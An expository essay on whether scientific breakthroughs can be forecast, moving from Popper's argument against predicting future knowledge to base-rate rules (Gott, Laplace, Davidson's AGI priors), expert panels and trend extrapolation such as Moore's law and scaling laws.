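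Peter Urbach challenged Popper's whole case against historicism in a 1978 article that asked whether any of his arguments was valid. Eerik Lagerspetz defended the argument about future knowledge against some of its critics in 2004, but he also found that it relies on a weak form of historicism. That is plausible, because Popper's first step assumes that knowledge will keep shaping history, which is itself a general claim about history's course. Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, holds that new scientific knowledge must pass tests of prediction. If so, unforeseeable discoveries would limit what social scientists can know, as well as how far ahead they can predict.

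### A machine that tries to predict itself

Popper said he had a proof, which he published in *The Open Universe* (1982), a book he had mostly written by 1962. He concluded that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

The machine could not predict its own future results even if it were given the true laws of nature and an exact description of its own parts, and made no errors. Suppose someone asks it at noon what result it will have reached by one o'clock. It has to trace everything it will do in the next hour, including the tracing itself. If that takes until one o'clock, the answer comes too late to be a prediction. If the machine finds a shortcut and prints the result at half past twelve, it has already reached the result by then, so it still has not predicted it.

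A related difficulty arises when a forecast can influence the outcome it predicts. Suppose a box with a red light and a green light receives a forecast of which light will come on, then switches on the other. Every forecast it receives will be wrong, even though the box is a simple mechanism with no will. Someone who kept their forecast from the box could be right every time. Scientists also read forecasts about their own fields, and a prediction that a problem is nearly solved may draw more of them to work on it.

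One predictor might get around Popper's proof by forecasting another, as the sealed envelope suggests. Suppose a laboratory's computer needs a year to finish a calculation. A rival with a computer ten times as fast could run the same program in about five weeks and learn the result nearly eleven months before the laboratory does.

Popper answered that the proof also covers groups of predictors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. He is right in this example. The rival predicted the laboratory's result only by discovering it first, and since both belong to the same society, that society had the answer after five weeks instead of a year.

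Even so, the proof rules out less than Popper's five-step argument needs. Mathematicians can often prove that a large number has factors without finding any of them. If such a number has 12 digits, its smallest factor above 1 must be less than a million, so a computer that tries a thousand candidates a second will find it within 17 minutes. Before the computer starts, anyone can say for certain that it will succeed, and by when, without knowing the factor. If it has already factored a thousand such numbers, anyone can also use its record to estimate the odds that it will factor the next one within a given time.

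Popper's proof therefore allows forecasts of named goals and forecasts stated as probabilities. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, credits Popper with showing only that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty." Research is rarely as orderly as a search for factors. Einstein had no list of candidate theories to try in turn, and nobody could have said by what date he would finish. But that difficulty comes from not knowing how long the search will take, which Popper's proof does not address.

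### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) illustrates the argument with a story. A Stone Age forecaster predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, a hub and spokes, and then realises that the wheel has now been invented. MacIntyre argued that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and that saying what a wheel is amounts to inventing it. He applied this to innovations that consist mainly of a radically new concept, so his claim is narrower than Popper's.

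The wheel suits this argument unusually well because describing one nearly amounts to explaining how to make it, which isn't true of most inventions. Mises Wire mentions that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to build a set. They could name the goal by describing what a television would do. The Stone Age forecaster could likewise have said that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads.

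Mathematics is an even clearer exception. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved exactly this 357 years later. Fermat also wrote that he had a proof, but he almost certainly didn't have a correct one. Anyone who states a conjecture has already stated a possible future theorem in full, and lacks only a good enough reason to believe it.

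Relativity suits MacIntyre's argument much better, since describing its new idea about time in advance would have amounted to announcing the theory.

Sometimes, though, scientists predict detailed facts that nobody has yet observed. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to predict an element with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density 5.9 times that of water. Four years later a French chemist found gallium, which has an atomic weight of 69.7 and a density of 5.9. Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune is another example.

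When somebody cited Mendeleev in an online debate about forecasting, a defender of Popper's view replied that Mendeleev's real discovery was the periodic pattern, and that the new elements merely conformed to it. The defender admitted that this might look like moving the goalposts. The distinction is reasonable, because people can predict what an existing theory implies but not what a theory that nobody has would imply. But the reply becomes empty if it is used every time a forecast succeeds, because then no success could count against Popper's claim. Popper himself held that some observation must be able to contradict a scientific claim. He could say that his own claim was a truth of logic and needed no such test, but then nobody could use it to tell which discoveries are foreseeable.

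### Questions nobody can ask yet

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher accepted that people can predict that a certain discovery will be made, but he thought they couldn't predict what it would be like, or even what questions future scientists would ask. An ancient Greek couldn't have understood a question about the half-life of californium, a radioactive element first made in 1950. The Greeks knew a great deal about swords, but they also lacked the concepts to ask whether a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity.

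Research aimed at one question can answer another. Louis Pasteur was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally gave some chickens a weakened culture of the disease. They fell ill and recovered. When he later injected them with a fresh culture, strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken, they stayed healthy. His earlier research plans would not have contained a forecast of this result.

Rescher also described a trade-off between how specific a forecast is and how likely it is to be correct. Someone who looks at a tree may be fairly sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet tall, and almost certain that it is between 15 and 35. Similarly, "someone will explain Mercury's orbit" was a safer forecast in 1910 than "someone will explain it by the curvature of space and time".

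Still, some questions stay open long enough for people to forecast an answer. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than three centuries, and an anomaly in Mercury's orbit went unexplained for 56 years. Rescher's point applies more to what such forecasts leave out. A forecasting tournament can include only questions that somebody has thought of. Its results may show how well people predict achievements they can name, but not how much of science's future those achievements will make up. In Rescher's comparison, geologists can estimate how much oil remains undiscovered because they know the size of the Earth, but nobody knows how much there is to know.

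### Prediction and prophecy

Popper never said that people can't predict anything about society. He accepted conditional predictions, which say that if one thing happens, another will follow, and he thought economists could test their theories with them. What he rejected was long-range prophecy, which says simply that something will happen. He knew that astronomers make unconditional predictions of eclipses. They can do this, he argued, because they know both the laws and the starting conditions, and because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, as modern society does not. (He also denied that a trend can support a prediction in the way a law can.)

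David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, instead distinguishes prediction from prophecy. He told Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that a legitimate prediction follows from a good explanation, while a prophecy claims to know what nobody can know yet. He gives the example of forecasting the energy supply in 1900. Scientists had only recently discovered radioactivity and didn't know that it could produce power, so no sensible forecast would have included nuclear reactors. Someone who had magically learned that reactors were coming might have predicted that the world would stop burning so much fossil fuel by mid-century, and that there would be no global warming. This would have been wrong too, because an environmental movement that nobody foresaw turned people against nuclear power.

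Deutsch argues that nobody can even say for certain which parts of the future new knowledge will not affect. Astronomers predict the orbit of Mars on the assumption that nobody will learn how to move the planet and decide to do so. Deutsch still thinks the prediction is reasonable, because moving Mars would take extreme changes in what people can do.

He also approves of some forecasts that sound like historicism. He praises *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, by the dissident Andrei Amalrik, for explaining why the Soviet system could not last, and the country broke up in 1991. He is equally pleased with an argument in Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, from about 1870, that there should be a continent in the south, as there is. Icebergs break off from glaciers, which form on land, and there are far more icebergs near the South Pole than near the North Pole.

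Deutsch is stricter about inventions. Walker asked him about a passage in one of his books that seemed to say people will stop dying of old age within a few lifetimes. Deutsch answered that if he had stated it as a prediction, it was a prophecy and a mistake. If he had only said what he expected, it was a personal conjecture with some grounds, because no known law of biology requires ageing to kill people. This is honest, but someone planning a pension system still needs to know how strongly to expect longer lives and how soon, whether Deutsch calls the answer an expectation or a prediction.

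Atomic energy became easier to foresee in the years before the first reactor. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a year after the discovery of the neutron. He reasoned that if some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, each reaction would set off two more, and a large enough mass would release enormous energy. This was the kind of conditional prediction Popper allowed. Szilard didn't know which element would work, or whether any would. Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium could be split, and experiments in 1939, some of them Szilard's, showed that splitting it released enough neutrons for a chain reaction.

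In the online debate that discussed Mendeleev, one participant suggested that hardly anyone except Einstein or someone close to him could have predicted nuclear weapons. The defender of Popper's view said that Szilard's case supported the argument, because Szilard already knew of the relevant discoveries and most of what remained was engineering, which people can forecast. The defender added that nobody in 1839 could have said anything useful about such weapons.

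That describes 1939 fairly well, but not 1933, when the most important discovery was still five years away. Szilard had identified the one missing fact on which everything depended. So there is a stage between complete ignorance and engineering when someone can describe the missing knowledge but can't yet supply it. A forecaster at that stage can say what to look for and may have some idea of how hard people are looking.

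### Wiles on the morning of 19 September 1994

The same defender of Popper gave a better example, Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, but a referee's questions exposed a serious gap. After a year of trying to repair it, he was close to giving up. On the morning of 19 September 1994, he took a last look at his method to understand why it failed, and saw that the reason for the failure made an earlier approach work. Nobody was better placed to judge the state of the problem, yet he was most discouraged just before he solved it. The defender concluded that nobody can know how far away a discovery is until they have made it, and that the same is true of AGI.

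Others in the debate replied that Wiles was deciding whether to continue, not trying to give an accurate probability. For that decision, he needed to know only whether success was likely enough to be worth the effort. He did take one more look, so he can't have thought the chance was zero.

The example also conflates predicting the day of a discovery with predicting that it will happen at all. A discovery can be fairly likely within a year even if its exact day is almost unpredictable. Suppose that on each of 300 working days Wiles had one chance in 300 of finding the idea he needed. A forecaster who knew this would have given him a 0.3% chance each morning, even on the day he found it. At the start, though, the forecaster would have given him a 63% chance of finding it at some point in the 300 days, since 1 − (299/300)³⁰⁰ is about 0.63.

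Nobody knew that the daily chance was one in 300, or that it was even roughly constant. This is the strongest point in the defender's favour. Wiles's own feelings could not have established the chance, so a forecaster would have needed outside evidence, such as how often mathematicians repair gaps in announced proofs of this kind. Wiles's story is poor evidence either way, because people remember it for its ending and don't retell the stories of mathematicians who took one last look at a failed proof and found nothing.

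### Probabilities for theories nobody has thought of

Forecasters who accept that certainty is impossible can still estimate probabilities, but this works less well for new theories than for named goals. The usual method is to divide 100% among the possible explanations, then use Bayes' theorem to change the shares as evidence comes in. Forecasters can't include the right explanation if nobody has thought of it yet.

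Philosophers deal with this by adding an entry for "some theory nobody has thought of", known as the catch-all. Imagine an astronomer in 1910 who gives a 50% chance that unseen matter near the Sun explains Mercury's orbit, 20% that a small change to Newton's law does, and 30% to the catch-all, C. The astronomer now wants the probability of an observation E, that starlight passing the edge of the Sun bends by about 1.7 arcseconds. If T₁ and T₂ are the two known explanations, the formula is

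P(E) = P(T₁)P(E | T₁) + P(T₂)P(E | T₂) + P(C)P(E | C).

P(E | T₁) means the probability of E if T₁ is true. Neither known explanation gives a reason to expect this bending, so we can assume their terms are close to zero. That leaves 0.3 × P(E | C), which nobody can work out because "some theory nobody has thought of" implies nothing about starlight. The probability of E could therefore be anything from 0 to 30%. General relativity later implied this amount of bending, and astronomers measured it during an eclipse in 1919.

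It is also difficult to assign a probability to a new theory once somebody thinks of it. In 1915 the astronomer would have had to move part of the catch-all's 30% to general relativity, but Bayes' theorem doesn't determine how much. The theorem applies when people learn new evidence about theories already on the list, not when they add a theory to it. John Earman discusses this problem in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), with general relativity as a leading example. One suggestion is to take a little probability from the catch-all for each new theory. If people did so repeatedly without ever adding any back, the catch-all would shrink toward zero, implying that there were almost no new theories left to think of.

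In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued from the historical record that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories as well as the ones they believed. He called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. His main concern was whether we should believe today's theories, but his argument also gives forecasters something like a base rate for such failures. They can predict with some confidence that a future theory will surprise everyone, but not what it will be.

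Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* goes further and argues that meaningful probabilities seem to require a complete list of outcomes. A coin can land only heads or tails, but nobody can list all future inventions, because people keep finding new uses for old things. Organs also gain new uses as species evolve. Some early fish had lungs that happened to affect their buoyancy, and these later evolved into swim bladders, which help fish control their depth. Nobody could have listed every possible use of a lung in advance.

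This argument is a good objection to assigning odds to each possible invention, but it doesn't apply to a yes-or-no question. "Will anyone explain Mercury's orbit by 1920?" has only two possible outcomes, however many theories might produce a yes. Choosing a probability is still difficult. A coin's symmetry suggests 50%, but nothing about Mercury's orbit suggests a figure in that way, so the forecaster has to use the record of similar problems or expert judgement.

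Deutsch would object to that too. He accepts a probability when it comes from a good explanation, as with the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, but he rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. The defender of Popper in the online debate compared such figures to a psychic's, but even a psychic's figures would be informative if they proved well calibrated over hundreds of questions, whether or not anyone could explain them. Ord's estimate can't be checked this way, and neither can a single forecast of a scientific revolution, so Deutsch's demand for an explanation is much more reasonable in those cases.

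### What the argument still rules out

Nobody can give a full and well-founded account of a new theory before anyone has it. This is almost true by definition, but it means that when experts can't say what idea will solve a problem, we learn little about how far away the solution is. They would be equally unable to say if it were coming next week, just as Wiles couldn't have described the repair to his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem the day before he found it.

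The argument also weakens any long-range forecast that new knowledge could overturn, as it overturned Malthus's. Forecasters can partly allow for this by reserving some probability for outcomes they haven't thought of, though they can't calculate how much.

This argument most weakens claims that something is impossible, because they have to cover even methods that depend on ideas nobody has had yet. A well-tested law can sometimes rule out every method, as the conservation of energy does for perpetual motion machines. Without such a law, an expert can claim at most that no known method will work.

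## Giving odds to a named achievement

A forecaster can give odds on a named goal without knowing how it will be achieved. For example, the prediction "Somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2041" doesn't specify what the proof will contain. In much the same way, a life insurer can set a fair price without knowing what will kill a particular customer. It needs a definition of death that nobody will dispute and a record of how long similar people have lived.

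Insurers have millions of deaths to count, though, while a forecaster of breakthroughs may have only a few dozen similar cases, or may know only how long the problem has gone unsolved.

### A rule that needs only the problem's age

Suppose that a problem has stood for T years, that somebody will eventually solve it, and that we have no reason to think it is near the beginning or the end of its life. If R is the number of years it has left, the share of its life already over is T/(T + R), and this share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Somebody will solve the problem within a further t years if R is less than t, which means that the share is greater than T/(T + t). The chance of that is

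1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t).

This rule produced the estimates of 37% for special relativity and 16% for general relativity. The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old on 11 October 2026, so the rule gives it an 8% chance of being solved within 15 years (15/182) and a 23% chance within 50 years (50/217). The rule gives a 0.07% chance for the next 40 days, during which somebody proved the hypothesis with AI.

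The astrophysicist Richard Gott (1993) called this the "delta t argument". He had first used it in 1969 on a visit to the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. The rule gave even odds that the wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and the wall fell 20 years later. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) recounts that Gott also made predictions for the 44 plays running on Broadway when his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the ranges he had given a 95% chance. But those ranges were so wide that a play that had been running for a year was expected to last anywhere from nine more days to 39 more years.

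In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Caves (2008) argues that the usual derivations of Gott's rule are flawed and that people should use it only for things with no identifiable time scale. He proposed a bet on how long a group of dogs would live. Dogs are a hard case for the rule because we know roughly how long they live, while the rule, taken literally, gives a 14-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 28. Gott told Physics World that the bet was biased against his theory and that he didn't make bets anyway.

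### Laplace's rule and its imaginary success

Pierre-Simon Laplace reached nearly the same formula in the early nineteenth century. His rule of succession assumes that the chance of success is the same every year but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 100% seems equally likely at the start. After n years of failure, the rule puts the chance of success next year at 1/(n + 2). The chance of at least one success in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1), which is close to t/(T + t) when n is large.

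On this view, the odds of solving a problem fall the longer it stays unsolved, even though the problem isn't getting harder. Ord explains that each year of failure is evidence that the yearly chance of success was low all along.

Laplace's rule gives different probabilities depending on how the past is divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If a seismologist treats the decade as one trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 1/3. If the seismologist treats it as ten yearly trials, the chance is 10/21, or about 48%. The answer shouldn't depend on this choice. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches 50%, which is the value of t/(T + t) when the observed period T and the forecast period t are both ten years.

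The improved rule still treats the event as if it had already happened once, which Sevilla and Erdil call a "virtual success." This makes very low yearly chances seem unlikely from the start. The assumption does little harm after a long record of failure, but it can do a lot after a short one. If mathematicians have worked on a hard new problem for a month, the rule gives them a 92% chance of solving it within the next year.

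### How long conjectures have stood

For mathematical conjectures, forecasters can use a historical record instead of the imaginary success. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list of conjectures that AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The fraction still open after a given time fits a curve that halves every 117 years, so about one open conjecture in 170 is resolved each year.

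On such a curve, a conjecture's age doesn't affect its chance of being resolved in a given year. A ten-year-old conjecture has a 6% chance of being resolved in the next ten years, whereas the age rule would give it 50%. The two methods happen to give almost the same odds for the Riemann hypothesis, about one in 170 a year, because it has been open for 167 years.

Bergal names several obvious biases in the list. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and a conjecture may have become famous only because it was hard.

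Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60. The data were consistent with conjectures being settled at a constant rate of about 1% a year, which implies an average wait of 100 years, but were not enough to establish it. The number of new conjectures had been growing by about 2% a year, so most of those on the list were young, and few were old enough to have stayed open for centuries. Four families of curves fitted the data about equally well.

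Hisano and Sornette also estimated a 41% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024. This problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every puzzle whose answer it can quickly check. An earlier estimate in *New Scientist*, based on only 18 problems, all of them solved, had been about 50%. P versus NP was still open at the end of 2024.

The 41% figure looks too high, though one miss at those odds is not a serious failure. A rate of 1% a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was first stated, to 2024. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years. For the remaining twelve, the same rate gives 11%, and the age rule gives 23%. Hisano and Sornette say that they also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, so they may have calculated the figure differently. Even so, a forecast based on past waiting times should count only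 the time that is left.

### Counting effort instead of years

A more basic objection to the original estimate, made in a letter to *New Scientist*, is that there are far more mathematicians than there used to be, and they have better tools. A year of work on the Riemann hypothesis in 2020 therefore achieved more than a year in 1860. We could account for this by applying the age rule to research effort instead of time. If people have already put an amount of work E into a problem and will put in a further amount e, the chance that they solve it is e/(E + e). When the new effort equals all past effort, the chance is one half, however long the work takes.

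If work on the Riemann hypothesis had grown by 2% a year since 1859, in line with Hisano and Sornette's figure for new conjectures, matching all the work done by October 2026 would take another 34 years. At a constant rate of work, it would take another 167. The table compares this approach with other ways of setting the odds, including Mayland's count of one solution in 700 problem-years for the Millennium Prize Problems.

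| Basis for the odds on the Riemann hypothesis, October 2026 | 40 days | 15 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution in 700 problem-years (Mayland) | 0.02% | 2% | 7% |
| Half of conjectures fall in 117 years (Bergal) | 0.06% | 9% | 26% |
| Age of the problem, 167 years | 0.07% | 8% | 23% |
| 1% of conjectures fall each year (Hisano and Sornette) | 0.11% | 14% | 39% |
| Research effort, growing 2% a year | 0.23% | 27% | 64% |

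The 15-year estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, though none uses any information about how a proof might work. Each estimate depends largely on what the forecaster chose to count.

All five estimates for the 40 days are tiny because they assume that work would continue at about its usual pace, which was a poor assumption by the summer of 2026. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős, and quoted the mathematician Noga Alon as saying that AI was dramatically changing how people do mathematical research. The chance was 9% if AI systems did a tenth as much work on the Riemann hypothesis in those 40 days as people had done since 1859, and 50% if they did as much.

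But nobody could have said in October which figure was right. A forecaster who counts effort instead of calendar time has to predict how much effort there will be and decide how many hours of a mathematician's time a machine's work is worth. The mathematician Daniel Litt doubts that human hours are a good measure of difficulty. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he points out that the best students get about an hour and a half for an olympiad problem, and that a professional mathematician would often need longer. Counting effort explains why a breakthrough can come much sooner than the calendar suggests, but forecasters can use it to give precise odds only if they can measure the effort.

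### Davidson's odds for AGI

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this kind of reasoning to AGI for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe about when AGI would arrive if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field, and had learned only how much work and computing power went into it each year and that nobody had yet built AGI.

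Counting from the start of AI research in 1956, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. Davidson rejected that figure because the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

He therefore let the chance of success in the first year be 1/N, where N could be much larger than Laplace's 2. On his usual assumptions, the chance of success in the next m years after n years of failure is then

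m/(N − 1 + n + m).

This is the age rule with N − 1 years of imaginary failure added to the field's record. Davidson preferred an N of 300. After 64 years of real failure, the chance of AGI within the next 16 years is then 16/379, or about 4%.

To choose N, Davidson looked at several reference classes. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for the fact that he had picked only successes. He considered how rarely a technology transforms work and society, which suggested a first-year chance below 1 in 130. He also checked that his method would not predict an implausible number of other great inventions. Bergal's conjectures suggested 1 in 170. They provided the best data, but he thought they were the least relevant because building AGI is not much like proving a theorem. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,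 which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036. He called all the arguments for these values fairly weak.

For his second estimate, he counted each 1% increase in the total work ever done on AI instead of each year. He set the odds so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same 4% chance as before. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, which raised the chance to 8%. For a third estimate, he counted each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Computing was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it, so the chance rose to 15%.

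Davidson combined the three clocks, gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and gave less weight to versions that implied AGI would probably have arrived already. His overall estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by 2025, which turned out to be the case.

In his framework, decades of failed attempts to build AGI count against confident forecasts that it is very near, but they cannot push the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Past failure alone therefore doesn't support the argument, sometimes made by sceptics, that AGI must be far off. Anyone with a lower figure must have some other reason to think the problem is exceptionally hard.

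Davidson argued at length that the framework's trials need not be real, because they are only a way to spread probability over a very uncertain length of time. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, who denied that AI research has a clear-cut "first trial", was therefore too harsh in calling the method useless. But the commenter is right that N has no obvious value, and N affects the result more than anything else. Sevilla and Erdil considered the approach solid where good reference classes exist, though they wanted a better argument for how quickly failure should lower the odds.

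*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that such rules treat each year as a new attempt with the same chance of success, although technology improves and later attempts ought to do better. Davidson's other clocks partly answer this objection. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* extended the idea by proposing to count the people interested in when AGI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially, a randomly chosen one will probably live near the end of the wait, and the median date is only one doubling away. That could mean a few years, but the result depends on the commenter's choice to count those people.

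Davidson deliberately gave his isolated forecaster no knowledge of what AI systems can do, which is the estimate's most serious limitation. This made the estimate a useful starting point in 2021, when people disagreed about how much to infer from existing systems. By late 2026, AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and a forecaster who ignored this would be discarding most of the relevant evidence.

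### How a professional set his odds

Professional forecasters adjust their base rates for such evidence. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, asks its participants to do this every month. Its experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

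One of the panel's first questions was about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems. Dan Mayland, who also helps run the panel, answered 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, and explained his reasoning to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Because "substantially" helping could mean almost anything, the organisers had specified that five specialists would have to agree that the AI had made an original, important contribution that probably could not have been made without it. Mayland still allowed for some people reading the wording more generously than others. The Clay Institute recognises a solution only after publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and the two-year wait that all but ruled out 2027. For the Poincaré conjecture, its announcement came seven years after publication.

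The wait also makes Mayland's 40% for 2030 bolder than it looks, because a proof would have to appear by the end of 2028 and be accepted quickly. Even the Riemann proof of November 2026 cannot count before late 2028.

To go from Mayland's base rate of roughly 4% to 40%, the odds must rise from 1:24 to 2:3, a factor of 16. His other evidence therefore had to be 16 times as likely if AI was about to succeed as if it wasn't.

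The most important evidence was Hassabis's statement that Google DeepMind might soon solve one of the problems. Later press reports suggested that he meant the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was a serious person or was exaggerating, and described this part of a forecaster's job as being "a bullshit filter". Hassabis knew things about his company's work that outsiders didn't, but he also had reasons to sound optimistic. If the head of an AI company would make such a statement half the time even when no solution was coming, hearing it could at most double the odds, and the remaining factor of eight had to come from elsewhere.

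Some of it came from the progress of AI in general. Mayland was unsure how much to read into AI's results on mathematical tests, because a Millennium problem demands much longer and deeper thought than a test question. But he also distrusted his own sense of difficulty, since some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. He thought there was a good chance of extremely powerful AI by 2040, which raised his estimate for that year to 80%.

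Finally, he did a pre-mortem, in which a forecaster imagines that the forecast was wrong and asks why. He might have believed too much hype or overestimated how hard the problems were for a machine. He thought the second mistake was more likely, because DeepMind was already using its AI on mathematics and the AI was not going to get worse.

Mayland's forecast required him to judge people, rules and the pace of a technology, but hardly any of it required knowing how to solve a Millennium problem. A different forecaster could reasonably have made other judgments and reached 15% or 60%.

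### When pooling helps and when it fails

Panels like LEAP combine forecasts partly because individual judgements vary so much. If one person trusts Hassabis too much and another too little, their errors tend to cancel out. Suppose that each forecaster's error is typically of size s and that any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r. The average of n forecasts then has a typical error of

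s√(r + (1 − r)/n).

If forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, averaging 100 forecasts cuts the error by 90%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging 100 forecasts cuts it by only 29%, and averaging a million would do hardly any better. People who have read the same articles and start from the same base rate tend to be wrong in the same direction.

The panel's experts and superforecasters both gave a median of about 20% for 2030, but they were working mostly from the same public evidence, so neither group's answer does much to confirm the other's. Experts from different professions also largely agreed. In the panel's first three rounds, only 32 of 408 comparisons between professions showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce.

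Pooling can also fail when forecasters know different things. If five people start from Mayland's 4% and each has a separate piece of evidence that doubles the odds, each will forecast about 8%, and the median will also be about 8%. Someone with all five pieces would double the odds five times and forecast 57%. But if all five people had seen the same piece of evidence, 8% would be right. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so an organiser can't tell which case applies without asking people for their reasons.

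Mayland suspected something like this when he saw how far his 40% was above the medians. Some of the others might never have seen Hassabis's statement, and others might have given more weight to the Clay Institute's rules. Discussion can fix that kind of gap, because somebody on the panel has the missing fact, but it can't supply a fact that nobody on the panel has. OpenAI announced the results of its unreleased model on 1 August 2026, so outsiders polled in July could not have allowed for them, however many took part.

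## Forecasting by extending measured trends

Anyone can extend a published series of measurements, whereas the members of a panel may all lack a crucial fact. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year. He extended the trend by ten years and predicted 65,000 components in 1975. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years, and the industry kept close to that pace for decades. Moore couldn't have known how anyone would make the chips of 2005, but he didn't need to know that to extend the trend.

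### Moore's law and Wright's law

Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. An older rule counts output instead of years. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by a fixed share each time total production doubled. If the first unit costs C₁, and a manufacturer has made x units so far, the next one costs about

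C(x) = C₁x⁻ᵇ.

Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. When b is 0.32, the cost falls 20% with each doubling, so going from 1,000 units to 8,000 cuts it almost in half.

The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too. If it grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law implies that cost falls at a steady rate bg, which is Moore's law. The difference matters to a government that wants to make solar panels cheaper by subsidising them, because the extra production brings the price down sooner under Wright's law but has no effect under Moore's law, where cost depends only on time.

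Nagy and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies. They fitted each law to the early years of a technology's record, predicted the later years, and compared the predictions with what happened. Wright's law was slightly more accurate than Moore's. For each additional year ahead, the square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew by about 0.025, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate.

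Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how wrong such a forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which falls by the same amount each year on average but also takes a random step that later years do not undo. Suppose a forecaster estimates the average from m years of data, and the random steps have a typical size of K. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error τ years ahead is

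K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from the random steps, and the second from misjudging the average. For example, if K is 15% and the forecaster has 30 years of data, the forecast will typically be off by a factor of about 1.2 after one year, 1.7 after ten and 3.2 after thirty. When Farmer and Lafond tested a refined version on past data for 53 technologies, the errors were about as large as it predicted.

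Few other methods of forecasting technology have tested error bars. But Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that had not clearly improved, so their results don't cover the risk that a promising technology fails to improve. They also forecast only costs, so anyone using their method to predict a breakthrough must also say what a lower cost would make possible.

### Scaling laws and the compute nobody could see

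A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of the computing used in training, or compute:

L(C) ∝ C⁻⁰·⁰⁵.

This law has the same form as Wright's law, but the exponent is much smaller. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Later versions include a minimum loss, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Developers can use such laws to predict a model's loss before training it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute.

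To predict the loss of next year's models, a forecaster also has to know how much compute they will use and how efficiently they will use it, and both have surprised outsiders. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each new GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern, but according to Epoch AI it used less compute than its predecessor. OpenAI did not have enough spare chips, and researchers had found ways to improve a model with less compute.

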